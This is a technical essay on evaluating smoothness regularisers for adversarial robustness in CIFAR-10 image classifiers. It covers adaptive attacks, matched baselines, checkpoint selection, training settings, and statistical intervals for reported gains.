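An adaptive attack is designed around the part of the model that the defence changed. A smoothness regulariser changes the shape of the loss around the training images. It adds no layer that an attacker could replace in the backward pass, so the attack should instead target the places and directions that the penalty left unconstrained.

Jacobian and gradient penalties act at the training images themselves, so the gradient is most likely to be uninformative close to an image. On the saddle from the second section, $50x_1x_2$, the gradient is zero at (0, 0), so PGD started there never moves, but from (0.01, 0.02) it follows the gradient (1, 0.5) and climbs to the corner (0.1, 0.1). The attack therefore needs a long first step and many random starts, including some near the edge of the permitted range.

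The next step is to choose the attack's loss. If the penalty flattened the cross-entropy or a probability, the attack should instead maximise the difference between a wrong class's logit and the correct class's, trying each wrong class in turn, because the logits can still vary with the image when the probability of the correct label is almost constant. Repeating the cross-entropy attack after dividing the logits by several constants takes little effort and shows whether their scale explains the apparent robustness. Croce and Hein's experiment on the Atzmon network is a template for this test.

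CURE penalises the curvature of the loss in only one direction, so an attack on a CURE model should begin with steps in other directions. Targeted attacks provide these because each wrong class has its own gradient. TASER mainly penalises sensitivity to changes that take an image off the surface of typical images. An adaptive attack could therefore use the score model to remove the off-surface part of each step, then continue with ordinary PGD from the point it reaches.

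If the gradient changes rapidly from point to point, the attack can average it over random neighbours, as Pintor and colleagues did for the k-winners-take-all network. They drew the neighbours from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the attack radius. The evaluator should try several values for the standard deviation, because the averaged gradient stays noisy if it is too small and loses the slope the attack needs if it is too large.

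Unlike most defences, regularisers also have a coefficient, λ, that the evaluator can vary. The evaluator can train models at λ = 0 and several larger values, then use the adversarial examples found for each model as starting points for attacking the model with the next larger λ. If the penalty gradually makes adversarial examples harder to find instead of removing them, a search that starts near an old example is more likely to succeed than one that starts from the original image. This search can adjust the old example, whereas an ordinary transfer attack only checks whether it still works.

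Software can automate part of the search for a stronger attack. Pintor and colleagues describe Adaptive AutoAttack, a program that tries many combinations of attack settings and losses. It outperforms AutoAttack by some margin but needs far more computing time. It does not check why an attack failed, and varying existing settings may not produce the change a particular defence requires. General advice has not been enough either. Pintor and colleagues note that researchers found inflated results for 13 defences published after the 2019 checklist.

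The baseline should face every attack added for the regularised model, with as many restarts and as much tuning. Some attacks, such as the straight-through approximation for MeanSparse, target a component that the baseline lacks. In that case, the evaluator can spend the same number of iterations on another strong attack against the baseline. Otherwise the extra effort lowers only the regularised model's measured robustness, and a real gain can look like a loss.

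## What must the baseline share with the regularised model?

The baseline should share everything with the regularised model except the regulariser: the training images and their augmentation, the network, the optimiser and its settings, the training attack, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and the final evaluation. Two models that meet this condition form a matched pair. Any other difference between them becomes part of the measured gain. On CIFAR-10, changing an ordinary training setting can change robust accuracy by more than most new regularisers do.

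### Three comparisons and the claims they support

A matched pair supports the causal claim that adding this term to this recipe raised robust accuracy. The recipe may still be poor, though. A weakly trained baseline leaves a lot of room for improvement, and changes that take less compute might bring the same gain.

To claim that a regulariser is worth using, researchers have to compare it with the best simpler method, tuned with equal care and given similar computing time. For a penalty added to adversarial training, the simpler method could be adversarial training with early stopping or with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

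A comparison with the best published models supports the claim that the finished classifier is as robust as any available. It is poor evidence of the regulariser's effect, because those models also differ from the classifier in size, training images and training time.

### TASER with and without data augmentation

Kozyra and Reinert's adversarial-training experiments show how much these comparisons can differ. They trained ResNet-18 networks with five forms of adversarial training and with ordinary training, each with and without TASER, their penalty based on the distribution of the training images. All the networks trained for 200 epochs without the usual data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images.

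Each network was attacked at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs at random nearby points. SPSA ran on a fixed set of 1,000 test images.

| Objective | AutoAttack, without TASER (%) | AutoAttack, with TASER (%) | Gain, AutoAttack | Gain, SPSA | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 10.6 | +10.6 | +21.9 | +16.25 |
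| PGD | 17.8 | 26.2 | +8.4 | +9.8 | +9.10 |
| TRADES | 18.9 | 27.7 | +8.8 | +4.4 | +6.60 |
| MART | 18.4 | 28.3 | +9.9 | +7.4 | +8.65 |
| TRADES + AWP | 27.3 | 29.9 | +2.6 | +1.7 | +2.15 |
| MART + AWP | 25.7 | 31.2 | +5.5 | +4.7 | +5.10 |

The headline result is a mean gain of 6.32 points over the five adversarial objectives, with clean accuracy 0.49 points lower. The gain is an average over the two attacks, which Kozyra and Reinert call a descriptive summary, warning that it is not accuracy against an attacker who can choose between the attacks for each image. Under AutoAttack alone, which was the stronger attack on every network, the mean gain is 7.04 points.

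These are matched pairs, and all six show a gain. Kozyra and Reinert then retrained TRADES with two kinds of augmentation. One version mirrors images at random. The full version also crops them at random from a padded copy, which shifts the picture slightly.

| Augmentation | AutoAttack, without TASER (%) | AutoAttack, with TASER (%) | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 29.4 | +7.4 | −1.3 |
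| Flips | 28.7 | 30.0 | +1.3 | −6.9 |
| Flips and crops | 34.4 | 25.7 | −8.7 | −12.2 |

As the baseline improves, the gain shrinks and then turns into a loss. The fully augmented baseline reaches 34.4%, which is higher than all three TASER models and every TASER model in the first table. The best TASER result in that table, 31.2%, also required MART and AWP. Flipping and cropping take almost no extra compute and improved robustness more than the penalty did.

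Kozyra and Reinert deserve credit for running this test and reporting it in the main text of their paper, where they describe the unaugmented gains as a proof of concept in a restricted setting. They suspect that the score model does not fit the augmented images, but add that optimisation or the strength of the penalty could also be responsible.

The mismatch explanation fits crops better than flips. A mirrored photograph is about as typical as the original, yet flips alone removed 6.1 of the 7.4 points. A plausible alternative is that the penalty was too strong, because λ was 1 by default. Setting λ to zero gives the baseline, so a small enough value should lose very little relative to it. The result shows that this implementation with λ = 1 does harm under full augmentation, but a smaller λ could still help. Another useful test would be to compute the penalty on the unaugmented image, as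 in the paper's experiments on corrupted images.

Even the fully augmented baseline is weak by current standards. The two best ResNet-18 entries on RobustBench that used neither extra nor synthetic images score 51.06% and 52.48%. Both come from papers with their own improvements to adversarial training, so they aren't plain baselines. But Fakorede and colleagues got 48.96% from ordinary TRADES on a ResNet-18 with flips and crops, which is 14.6 points more than Kozyra and Reinert got. The choice of comparison therefore decides how good the unaugmented TRADES model with TASER looks, at 27.7%:

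| Baseline for the TASER model | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, same recipe | 18.9 | +8.8 |
| TRADES + AWP, same recipe | 27.3 | +0.4 |
| TRADES with flips and crops | 34.4 | −6.7 |
| Best ResNet-18 on RobustBench without added images | 52.48 | −24.8 |

TASER's gain of 0.4 points over AWP is too small to be meaningful, since two separately trained versions of the unaugmented TRADES baseline differ by 3.1 points (18.9% and 22.0%). AWP also added less to the training time of TRADES than TASER did (16% versus 27%) and left clean accuracy 2.3 points higher.

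### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Training programs save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. In ordinary training the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this is not true of adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, lowering the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on the test set reached 56.8% under ten-step PGD. It then fell 8.2 points to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising, a pattern called robust overfitting.

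The same pattern appeared with other datasets and with TRADES. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent it and gave lower peak robust accuracy. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but had the same kind of gap between the best and last checkpoints.

Zhang and colleagues had stopped their TRADES training one epoch after cutting the learning rate, close to the peak. Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end and compared both methods at both points:

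| Method | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 55.9 | 49.4 |

Comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the last PGD checkpoint gives TRADES a gain of 7.3 points. TRADES is 0.9 points behind PGD training when both use their best checkpoint, and 0.8 points ahead when both use their last. Early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7% on the same architecture and under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the recent improvements on PGD training. Their evidence comes from PGD attacks, so it would understate the benefit of a method that mainly helps against other attacks.

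They also tried other remedies for overfitting on a smaller network. The last column of the next table gives the highest robust accuracy that any checkpoint reached on the test set. The column before it gives the average robust accuracy over the last five epochs or, for early stopping, the robust accuracy of the checkpoint selected using validation images.

| Remedy | Final model (%) | Best checkpoint on the test set (%) |
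|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1 | 53.3 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| Cutout (hiding a patch of each image) | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| Semi-supervised learning with extra images | 52.9 | 59.8 |

Even with each remedy at its best hyperparameter setting, none of the final models beat early stopping. Only the extra images raised peak accuracy by much, and the accuracy of the models trained with them varied widely from epoch to epoch. Part of the 59.8% therefore comes from luck, because it is the highest of many noisy results.

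Choosing the checkpoint on the test set leaks information about the test images into the model and favours whichever method's robust accuracy fluctuates more during training. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and chose the checkpoint by robust accuracy on those. They lost only 0.2 points compared with choosing on the test set. A matched pair should use the same held-out images and the same selection attack for both models.

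*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) confirms that the choice of checkpoint can decide a comparison. It tests BETA, a method that treats attacking and training as two linked optimisation problems. At the checkpoint chosen on validation images, BETA performs about as well as PGD training, TRADES and MART. At the last checkpoint it is well ahead, because it avoids robust overfitting. Both results are useful, but only the last-checkpoint result would suggest that BETA makes a more robust classifier, and a user who stops training early would see little benefit.

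In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a small difference between the methods changes the conclusion. The paper compares its own method, RPAT++, with the earlier ReBAT on the same small network. Under AutoAttack, RPAT++ leads by 0.28 points at the best checkpoints (51.00% against 50.72%) and by 0.01 points at the final ones. ReBAT can also train against a larger radius of 10/255, which the paper describes as not entirely fair by the usual standard. The paper therefore rightly adds a separate comparison in which both methods use the larger radius.

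The training radius also affects how much the choice of checkpoint matters. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is more severe at larger radii and fairly slight at 2/255.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) finds that models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, learn faster early on than those trained with SGD or AdamW but can still lose a lot of robustness by the last checkpoint. The paper measures robustness to attacks in several norms at once and recommends choosing checkpoints by this measure on validation images, rather than by clean accuracy or robustness in a single norm. Running the full AutoAttack ensemble after every epoch would be too slow, so most researchers who report AutoAttack results select checkpoints with PGD. If the regulariser might mask gradients, they should test a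 few of the leading checkpoints with a stronger attack before choosing one.

### Weight decay and other training details

Early stopping did not fully explain why the PGD baseline of Rice and colleagues was so strong. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed that the baseline beat the original network of Mądry and colleagues even without early stopping, and looked for other differences. They tabulated the settings of 21 adversarial-training methods on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256, and only two methods stopped training early. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, was 0.0002 in nine methods, 0.0005 in eight and 0.0001 in four.

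They then varied one setting at a time and always reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. The WideResNet-34-10 network has 34 layers, each ten times the standard width.

| Change to PGD training | Network | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19 → 46.43 | −0.20 |
| SGD replaced by Adam | ResNet-18 | 48.51 → 44.04 | +0.68 |
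| SGD replaced by AdamW | ResNet-18 | 48.51 → 42.39 | −0.84 |
| Training attack cut short once it succeeds | ResNet-18 | 48.51 → 46.04 | +4.04 |
| Label smoothing of 0.3 | ResNet-18 | 48.51 → 49.24 | −0.01 |

The first row matters most when comparing regularisers. A fivefold change in weight decay moved robust accuracy by almost six points but clean accuracy by only a fifth of a point, so a reader who compares only the models' clean accuracy would miss the difference. Cutting the training attack short lowered accuracy by only 0.36 points under ten-step PGD but by 2.47 under AutoAttack, so a weak evaluation can hide this difference between two models.

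Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, made little difference. Pang and colleagues still advise evaluating a defence carefully when it uses label smoothing, because smoothing may mask gradients.

They retrained TRADES as well, which makes it possible to compare TRADES and PGD training on the same WideResNet-34-10 with the same weight decay:

| Weight decay | PGD training (%) | TRADES (%) | Gain |
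|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 | +2.22 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 | +1.64 |

Within each row, where the settings match, TRADES gains about two points. Between rows, it can gain 5.11 points (53.83% against 48.72%) or lose 1.25 (50.94% against 52.19%). The comparison that shows a loss resembles one from 2020, when researchers compared TRADES at its original weight decay with the improved PGD baseline. Under AutoAttack and with matched settings, TRADES seems to have a real but modest advantage over early-stopped PGD training.

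A table can still contain this error if each method keeps the default settings from its own paper. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) lists each method's default weight decay, which is 0.0002 for TRADES and MART and 0.0005 for AWP. On RobustBench, AWP leads TRADES by 3.09 points on the same architecture (56.17% against 53.08%). Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005, at the original radius of 0.031, and it reached 54.64%. That would halve AWP's lead to 1.53 points.

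Following a default is therefore not enough. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) gives a better example. It trains ResNet-18 networks with PGD, TRADES and MART using one recipe: SGD for 110 epochs, a batch size of 256, a weight decay of 0.0005, three cuts in learning rate and a ten-step attack. It selects every checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out images.

These results suggest why the TASER baselines are so low. Kozyra and Reinert used Adam and a weight decay of 0.0001, and in the experiments of Pang and colleagues each of these choices alone lowered the score by four to six points. Kozyra and Reinert trained on all 50,000 images for 200 epochs, and their description of these runs mentions no validation split and no rule for choosing a checkpoint. If they evaluated the last checkpoint, robust overfitting could have lowered the score by several more points. The three effects overlap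 and were measured on different networks and with different attacks, so they cannot be added up, and only new runs could show how much each contributed.

Robust overfitting would also help explain the pattern of the gains. If TASER mainly slows overfitting, it should help most where nothing else slows it. Data augmentation and flatness methods such as AWP are both known to reduce overfitting, and the TASER gain on TRADES shrank from 8.8 points to 2.6 with AWP and from 7.4 to 1.3 with flips. This cannot explain the loss of 8.7 points under full augmentation. Comparing each model at its best validated checkpoint would test the explanation directly.

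### Equal settings and equal tuning

Using the same settings for both models can favour one of them. Weight decay is itself a regulariser, so a model with an additional penalty may work best with less of it, and a value tuned for one model can handicap the other. Two comparisons are therefore better than one. The first uses identical settings and isolates the effect of the penalty. In the second, researchers tune each method on the same validation images with the same number of training runs, which shows how the methods compare at their best. If researchers try ten values of λ, they should also run ten trials for the baseline, varying its weight decay, learning rate and, for TRADES, the coefficient β.

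Fakorede and colleagues come close to a matched comparison for their standard-deviation penalty. Both models in each pair use flips and crops, SGD, and the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and results are averaged over three runs. On ResNet-18, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.95% to 49.56% with PGD training and from 48.96% to 50.80% with TRADES. The tuning was unequal because they tuned the penalty's coefficient on validation images but left the baselines' other settings at the values from the original papers.

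In this case the extra tuning probably made little difference. On WideResNet-34-10, PGD training with the penalty scored between 53.16% and 53.57% for every coefficient from 1 to 4, and the baseline scored 51.92%. Even the worst of these coefficients would have given a gain of 1.24 points, compared with 1.65 for the chosen one. Readers can check this because the whole sweep was published. The baseline might still have improved with a search of its own.

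MART does much worse in the same study. Its RobustBench entry scores 12.25 points higher than the network of Mądry and colleagues (56.29% against 44.04%), but it was also trained on extra images. When Fakorede and colleagues used a shared recipe without extra images, MART scored 51.11% and plain adversarial training 51.92%. The MART figure may be a little low, because its remaining settings came from a paper that used a different learning rate and weight decay.

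### Extra images, architecture and compute

Extra training images have a larger effect than any regulariser described so far. On RobustBench, AWP scores 56.17% without them and 60.04% with them. A network trained with the decoupled Kullback-Leibler (KL) loss scores 57.09% without them and 67.73% with 20 million synthetic images. In both cases the architecture also differs, with a WideResNet-34-10 producing the lower score and a WideResNet-28-10 the higher. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) provides a cleaner comparison because both of its results use a WideResNet-70-16, which reaches 57.14% on the standard training set and 65.87% with extra images, a difference of 8.73 points.

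Comparing the two losses across these conditions would be badly misleading. The decoupled KL network trained with synthetic images is 11.56 points ahead of the AWP network trained without them, but the lead is only 0.92 points when both are WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without added images. The leaderboard makes this mistake easy because its extra-data column does not count synthetic images. The decoupled KL entries at 67.73% and 57.09% have the same mark in that column, and only a note beneath the title mentions the 20 million synthetic images used for the first.

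*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of synthetic images more directly. They trained a vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolution, changing only the mixture of real and synthetic images. Under a 40-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images only, 66.73% when a fifth of the images were synthetic and 73.77% when nine-tenths were. If a paper introduces both a regulariser and a new source of images, the baseline should therefore be trained with the same proportion of those images.

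The effect of architecture is easiest to see when one paper trains several networks on the same data. RobustBench lists four networks from the 2021 paper *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, each trained with one million synthetic images. Robust accuracy rises from 56.66% for a PreActResNet-18 to 60.73% for a WideResNet-28-10, 64.20% for a WideResNet-70-16 and 64.58% for a WideResNet-106-16. If the baseline's architecture differs from the regularised model's, even by as little as 28 layers versus 34, that is a reason to retrain the baseline with the same architecture.

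Wu and colleagues also show how much training time can contribute to a reported gain. Their largest transformer reached 74.97% robust accuracy, 3.9 points above the WideResNet that had led the leaderboard at 71.07%. But the transformer trained for 10,000 epochs and the WideResNet for 2,000. After 2,000 epochs the same transformer scored 72.17%, a lead of 1.1 points, and the other 2.8 points came with the longer training. They also switched to the Lion optimiser. To test whether that alone explained the gain, they retrained a WideResNet-28-10 with Lion, and its robust accuracy rose only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

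Longer training kept helping with so many synthetic images, but Rice and colleagues found that it did harm on the standard 50,000 images. A baseline trained for the same number of epochs as the regularised model may have trained for too long or not long enough, so researchers should use validation images to choose the length for each model, up to a shared limit on computing time. If the regulariser makes training 27% slower, as TASER did with TRADES, researchers can use the same extra time to give the baseline more attack steps, a slightly larger network or AWP.

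## How should the size of a gain be expressed, and when does it exceed chance?

A report should give the gain in percentage points, along with both robust accuracies and an interval that accounts for chance in both the test images and training. Other ways of expressing the same result can make it look several times larger or smaller. Two networks trained with the same recipe rarely score the same, so a gain of half a point may be due to chance alone.

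### Four ways to express one result

Let $a_b$ and $a_r$ be the robust accuracy of the baseline and the regularised model, and let $c_b$ and $c_r$ be their clean accuracy. In Kozyra and Reinert's experiments without augmentation, adding TASER to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.90% to 27.70% and lowered clean accuracy from 67.07% to 65.61%.

| Measure | Formula | TRADES with TASER |
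|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | $a_r-a_b$ | +8.8 points |
| Relative increase in robust accuracy | $(a_r-a_b)/a_b$ | 47% |
| Relative reduction in robust error | $(a_r-a_b)/(1-a_b)$ | 11% |
| Share of initially correct images that survive | $a_r/c_r$ compared with $a_b/c_b$ | 28.2% → 42.2%, or +14.0 points |

All four are correct, and a paper could report any of them as "the improvement". Only the first counts images in a way that doesn't depend on the starting point, because a gain of 8.8 points always means 880 more correct labels per 10,000 images under attack.

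The same gain in points gives a larger relative increase when the baseline is weak. If the 8.8 points were added to a baseline of 60%, the relative increase would be 15% instead of 47%, but the relative reduction in error would rise from 11% to 22%. Neither measure is suitable for comparing papers whose baselines differ.

The relative increase is not meaningful when the baseline is near zero. TASER raised the normally trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 10.60%, so calculating the relative increase would require dividing by zero. If the baseline network had classified just one image in 1,000 correctly under attack, the relative increase would have been 10,500%.

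The survival share has a different fault, because it divides by clean accuracy and a model can therefore improve its score by getting more unmodified images wrong. When Kozyra and Reinert trained TRADES with flips, TASER raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.9. The survival share rose by 6.2 points, from 39.7% to 45.9%, mostly because the denominator shrank. Papers that report an attack's success rate usually calculate it on initially correct images. That rate equals one minus the survival share, so it has the same fault.

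### Averages over several attacks

An average over attacks makes a poor headline number because it doesn't measure accuracy against any particular attacker. The normally trained network with TASER kept 10.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 27.90% under SPSA, the black-box attack. Kozyra and Reinert report the mean, 19.25%, but caution that it is only a descriptive summary. The network's robust accuracy is at most about 10.6%, because AutoAttack alone lowers it that far.

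Adding a weak attack can raise the average accuracy across attacks. For example, an attack that changes nothing leaves the network at its clean accuracy of 70.92%, and including it would raise the mean from 19.25% to 36.5%.

The effect of averaging on a gain is harder to predict. Averaging raised the gain for ordinary training from 10.6 points to 16.25 but lowered the TRADES gain from 8.8 to 6.6. It also changed which form of adversarial training seems to benefit most, from MART under AutoAttack (9.9 points) to plain PGD training in the averaged table (9.1 points).

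Separate figures for each attack also let readers catch mistakes. For MART with AWP and TASER, an earlier version of the TASER paper listed 34.00% under AutoAttack and 44.50% under SPSA. Their mean is 39.25%, but the headline table gave 37.40%. The current version lists 31.20% and 43.60%, which do average 37.40%.

### Curves, areas and medians

Accuracy at a single radius does not show how a model behaves at other radii. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, therefore proposed plotting robust accuracy against the size of the allowed change. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argue that measurements at single points miss properties that a reliable comparison needs. Scionis and colleagues go further and want to base robustness evaluation on the curve.

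On such a curve, $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the share of images whose smallest harmful change $d_i$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, with $d_i=0$ for an image that the model gets wrong unmodified. The area under the curve is

$$ \int_0^\infty\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i.$$

The area therefore equals the average smallest change. The median smallest change is the radius at which the curve falls to 50%. An invented test set of five images is enough to make these summaries disagree (sizes in units of 1/255):

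| Model | Smallest changes | Accuracy at 8/255 | Mean (area) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 9, 9, 10, 11 | 80% | 7.8 | 9 |
| B | 0, 5, 7, 20, 30 | 40% | 12.4 | 7 |

Model A is twice as accurate at 8/255, but model B has the larger area because two of its images are very hard to attack. Failed attacks can also distort the area more. If the attack missed a change of size 9 on B's last image, the correct mean would be 8.2 instead of 12.4, while B's accuracy at 8/255 and its median would stay the same.

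A CIFAR-10 comparison shows the same reversal. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, trained networks with their own smoothness regulariser and compared them by a measure they call the Accuracy-Robustness Area. They measure the size of a change to an image by its root-mean-square, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, and count only the area above the accuracy of a naive classifier (10% on CIFAR-10). If accuracy falls in a straight line from its clean value $A$ to the naive value $N$ at size $S$, the area is that of a triangle, $\tfrac12 S(A-N)$.

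| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Size at which accuracy reaches 10% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 90.9 | about 0.03 | 0.0124 |
| ResNet-44 of Woods and colleagues | 68.4 | about 0.07 | 0.0197 |

Woods and colleagues' regularised network is 59% better by area, but it is less accurate than the adversarially trained network for every change smaller than about 0.013 (an ℓ2 norm of 0.72). At the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (a change of 0.009), the adversarially trained network would lead by about 67% to 61% in accuracy if the curves were straight lines. The regularised network's whole advantage in area therefore comes from changes larger than 0.013, and Woods and colleagues say that an image changed by 0.013 is generally indistinguishable from the original.

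Woods and colleagues favour the area because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary radius. That is true, but it gives every radius the same weight, and a reader who cares about small changes would weight them differently. They also evaluated their methods with only a variant of PGD. They left out gradient-free attacks, partly because their methods change only the network's regularisation or make its gradients clearer. But regularisers can also mask gradients, so the area needs checking with other attacks.

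The headline gain should be measured at a radius that the researchers chose before testing. The paper should show the two curves in one plot beside it, since the gain at a single radius doesn't show where they cross. If the paper also reports an area, it should state the largest radius included.

### Chance in the choice of test images

The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 stand in for all the pictures of these ten classes that a classifier might meet. A different 10,000 would give a slightly different accuracy. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error, the typical size of this chance difference, is

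$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Test images | Standard error at 50% accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |

When two models are tested on separate sets of images, the squared standard error of the gain is the sum of the models' squared standard errors. With 10,000 images per set and accuracies near 50%, the standard error of the gain is about 0.71 percentage points.

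Researchers nearly always test both models on the same images, however, and can do better by comparing the results image by image. Suppose 600 of 10,000 images survive the attacks only on the regularised model ("won") and 450 survive only on the baseline ("lost"). The other 8,950 have the same result on both. With $w$ images won and $l$ lost,

$$\text{gain}=\frac{w-l}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{(w+l)-\frac{(w-l)^2}{n}}.$$

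The gain is 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.32, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. Treating the two models as independent samples would have given an interval from about 0.1 to 2.9. Pairing narrows the interval because images that are easy or hard for both models cancel out of the comparison.

McNemar's test addresses the same question by treating each changed image as a coin flip. If the regulariser made no difference, the 1,050 changed images should split about evenly, 525 each way, with a standard deviation of 16. The observed count of 600 is 4.6 standard deviations above 525. On a test set of 1,000 images with the same proportions (60 won, 45 lost), the gain would still be 1.5 points, but its standard error would be 1.02 points, so chance could easily explain the result.

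Readers can't reconstruct $w$ and $l$ from two accuracies, so a paper should report both counts or, better, release a file with the worst-case result for every test image and model.

### What a bootstrap interval covers

A bootstrap estimates a 95% interval for the gain by simulation. The evaluator randomly draws images from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the test set, then recalculates the gain on that sample. After several thousand such samples, the middle 95% of the recalculated gains form the interval. The bootstrap is paired if both models' results are kept together for each drawn image.

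Kozyra and Reinert report bootstrap intervals for all their gains without augmentation. For TRADES, the averaged gain is 6.60 points, with an interval from 3.70 to 9.40. They state that AutoAttack ran on the full test set unless otherwise noted, but it appears to have run on a smaller sample. If each attack used 1,000 images and every set of results is treated as independent, the standard-error formula gives an interval of ±2.8 points, close to the published ±2.85. With 10,000 images for AutoAttack, it would give ±2.2. All twelve AutoAttack accuracies in their breakdown are also whole tenths of a percent, as 1,000 images would produce, whereas the clean accuracies use both decimal places.

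This matters most for the smallest gain. Adding TASER to TRADES with AWP raised the averaged measure by 2.15 points, with an interval from −0.80 to 5.10. A paired analysis might well exclude zero. Under AutoAttack alone the gain is 2.6 points, or a net 26 images if the test used 1,000. If 63 images became correct and 37 became incorrect, the standard error is 1.0 point and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the counts were 163 and 137, the standard error is 1.7 points and chance could easily explain the gain. Distinguishing these cases requires the results for individual images.

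The interval for the mean gain over the five adversarial objectives, 5.06 to 7.60, is much narrower. Its width is what five independent experiments would give, but the SPSA tests all used the same 1,000 images. If TASER corrects the classification of an image under one objective, it is probably more likely to do so under another, so treating the objectives as independent makes the interval too narrow. Ignoring the fact that both models were tested on the same images makes it too wide, and it's hard to say which error is larger.

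An interval that includes zero does not establish equal performance. The mean change in clean accuracy over the same five objectives was −0.49 points, with an interval from −1.09 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with a loss of a full point. The abstract of the earlier version claimed that TASER improved robustness without a statistically significant loss of clean accuracy, and the current version adds this caveat. To show that a loss is negligible, researchers should decide before testing how large a loss they would accept, then check that the whole interval stays within that limit.

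Resampling the test images doesn't change the two trained networks or the attack results, so a bootstrap interval can't reflect an attack that works worse on one of the models. That error can be much larger than the sampling error. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network with 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. A bootstrap on the PGD results for 10,000 images would have given an interval of about ±1 point around an accuracy that was almost nine points too high.

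Nor does it allow for the luck of a training run.

### Chance in training

Training starts from random parameters and goes through the images in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and changing it produces a different network. Researchers usually want to know whether training with a regulariser improves robustness, and comparing one network trained with it to one trained without it tests each training method only once.

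The variation in robust accuracy between seeds depends on the method and the attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* trained three WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with each of four fast methods, which use one-step attacks. At a radius of 2/255, the spread in AutoAttack accuracy was between 0.37 and 0.68 points for each method. At 10/255, the spread was 0.59 and 0.89 points for two of the methods, and the other two had collapsed to 0.00% accuracy in every run.

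*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) lists individual results for five runs of a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Clean accuracy varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points.

For attacks that alter only a few pixels, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports spreads of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, labelled as variances in the table caption but as standard deviations in the text. The paper concludes that seed variation does not outweigh the gains. That is less certain for the smallest difference in the table, between two variants of the paper's own method that score 63.0% and 62.1%. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of this difference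 is about 0.5 points, so three runs of each variant are too few to separate them.

Some measures vary far more across seeds than others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds a standard deviation of 28.8% in certified robustness over ten seeds, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst. It cites Picard (2021), who trained ImageNet classifiers with 50 seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.1% in clean accuracy and a gap of 0.5%. Researchers therefore can't assume that the seed spread of one measure applies to another.

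With $k$ runs of each method and standard deviations $s_r$ and $s_b$ between runs, the standard error of the mean gain is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_r^2+s_b^2}{k}}.$$

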